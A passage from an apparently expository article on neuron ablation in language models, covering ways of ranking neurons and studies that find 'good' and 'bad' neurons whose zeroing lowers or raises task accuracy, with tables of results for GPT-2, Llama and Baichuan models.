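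Zeroing whole neurons hardly affected Llama's general abilities as measured by MMLU, where its accuracy went from 53% to between 51% and 53%. Its perplexity rose from 7.0 to between 11.6 and 12.8, or to about 8 when only the ranges were zeroed. A researcher who checked only MMLU would have concluded that the ablation was specific to one DBpedia category, although it lowered accuracy on the others by 91 points.

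### Three ways to choose the neurons

For the emotion task, Haider and colleagues ranked neurons in three ways and zeroed the top 30% of each ranking. The first column of results uses average absolute activation. The other two use the weights of a sparse linear probe and Antverg and Belinkov's probeless ranking. Each cell gives the change in points for the target emotion and for the other emotions.

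| Model | Largest activation | Probe weights | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −73.5 / −10.3 | −5.2 / −1.8 | −52.4 / −8.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −80.5 / −51.1 | −17.7 / −16.9 | −75.1 / −75.1 |

Ranking neurons by activation damages the target most, so the rest of the paper uses that ranking. It does more damage partly because it picks the neurons that zeroing changes most. In Llama, neither of the other rankings separates the target from its neighbours. The Llama figures are rough, because this comparison gives a loss of 51.1 points on other emotions, while the paper's main results give 69.6 for what appears to be the same ablation.

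The drop in accuracy also depends on the layer. When Haider and colleagues ablated neurons in one layer of GPT-2 at a time, ablating layer 2 or 3 lowered accuracy by about 70 points on the target emotion and more than 50 on the others. Ablating the last layer lowered it by 57 and 6 points. They chose late layers for this reason, so their results show the method where it works best.

### Neurons whose removal raises accuracy

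The rankings described so far were all designed to find neurons that a task needs. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) also looked for neurons that hinder a task. They tested frozen versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Baichuan 2 7B on four multiple-choice tasks: naming an entity's type, splitting a sentence into phrases, judging sentiment and answering common-sense questions.

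They applied integrated gradients, the method used to find Llama's noun and verb neurons, to estimate each feed-forward neuron's effect on the probability of the correct option relative to the three wrong ones. To reduce the influence of lucky guesses, they asked each question three times with the options in a different order. They dropped neurons that helped on some examples and hurt on others, then labeled the 100 neurons with the highest total scores "good" and the 100 with the lowest "bad". They selected these neurons using only five examples per task.

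If the bad neurons really hold the model back, zeroing them should raise accuracy. The table converts the paper's relative changes into percentage points.

| Model | Entity types | Phrases | Sentiment | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60 → 66 | 43 → lower | 56 → 70 | 56 → 61 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 70 → 83 | 53 → 61 | 54 → 71 | 67 → 74 |
| Llama 2 13B | 74 → 76 | 44 → 46 | 57 → 57 | 66 → 71 |

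Accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 cases, though some of the 13B model's gains were very small. Intervening on 100 random neurons changed accuracy by less than 1% on average. The test set made gains easier to find, because half of its questions were chosen because Llama 2 7B had answered them wrongly. But the selection used only that model's mistakes, and Baichuan gained the most, so the selection can't explain the whole effect. Some bad neurons may favour one answer, such as "neutral" for sentiment, in which case removing them would correct a bias without improving the model's understanding.

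Li and colleagues also report that acting on good and bad neurons together works better than acting on either group alone, and take this as evidence that the two groups work against each other. The comparison favours the combination because they tried mixtures from all good to all bad in steps of 10% and reported the best result.

Shared neurons were also a problem in the study by Li and colleagues, where neurons selected for more than one task affected all four. In Baichuan, acting on 100 of these common neurons to lower accuracy cut it by an average of 53%, almost the same as the 54% for neurons selected for each task. Once Li and colleagues excluded the common neurons, the remaining ones affected mainly their own task. Onami and colleagues got a similar result with a stricter definition of shared neurons, excluding only those common to all seven tasks.

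The threshold mattered less for common sense in Llama 2 7B, where zeroing good neurons and doubling bad ones removed 17% of the accuracy with 10 neurons, 50% with 100 and 53% with 500. The curve levels off because accuracy has by then fallen from 56% to about 26%, which is about what guessing among four options would give. Unlike the models in the legal study, Llama still gave answers at that point.

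A neuron can also be good for one task and bad for another. When Li and colleagues amplified the good neurons for sentiment and zeroed the bad ones, sentiment accuracy rose by 10.7% of its original value and common-sense accuracy fell by 11.8%. Doing the same with the common-sense neurons raised common-sense accuracy by 10.7% and lowered sentiment accuracy by 18.3%.

These results suggest that an ablation curve can rise as well as fall. Suppose the good neurons add 5 to the score of the correct answer and the bad ones subtract 3, leaving a margin of 2. Zeroing the bad neurons first raises the margin to 5, and then zeroing the good ones lowers it to 0, so the curve rises before it falls. Zeroing a random fifth of all the neurons removes about a fifth of both the good and bad contributions, which reduces the margin to 1.6. The answer stays the same, so the random baseline looks flat even though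 every neuron affects the margin.

The order of ablation has to reflect both the size and the direction of each neuron's effect. Predictivity doesn't show the direction, because a neuron that tracks the label perfectly could push the model towards either the right answer or the wrong one. A ranking by predictivity can put both kinds near the top, and their effects may partly cancel when they are ablated together.
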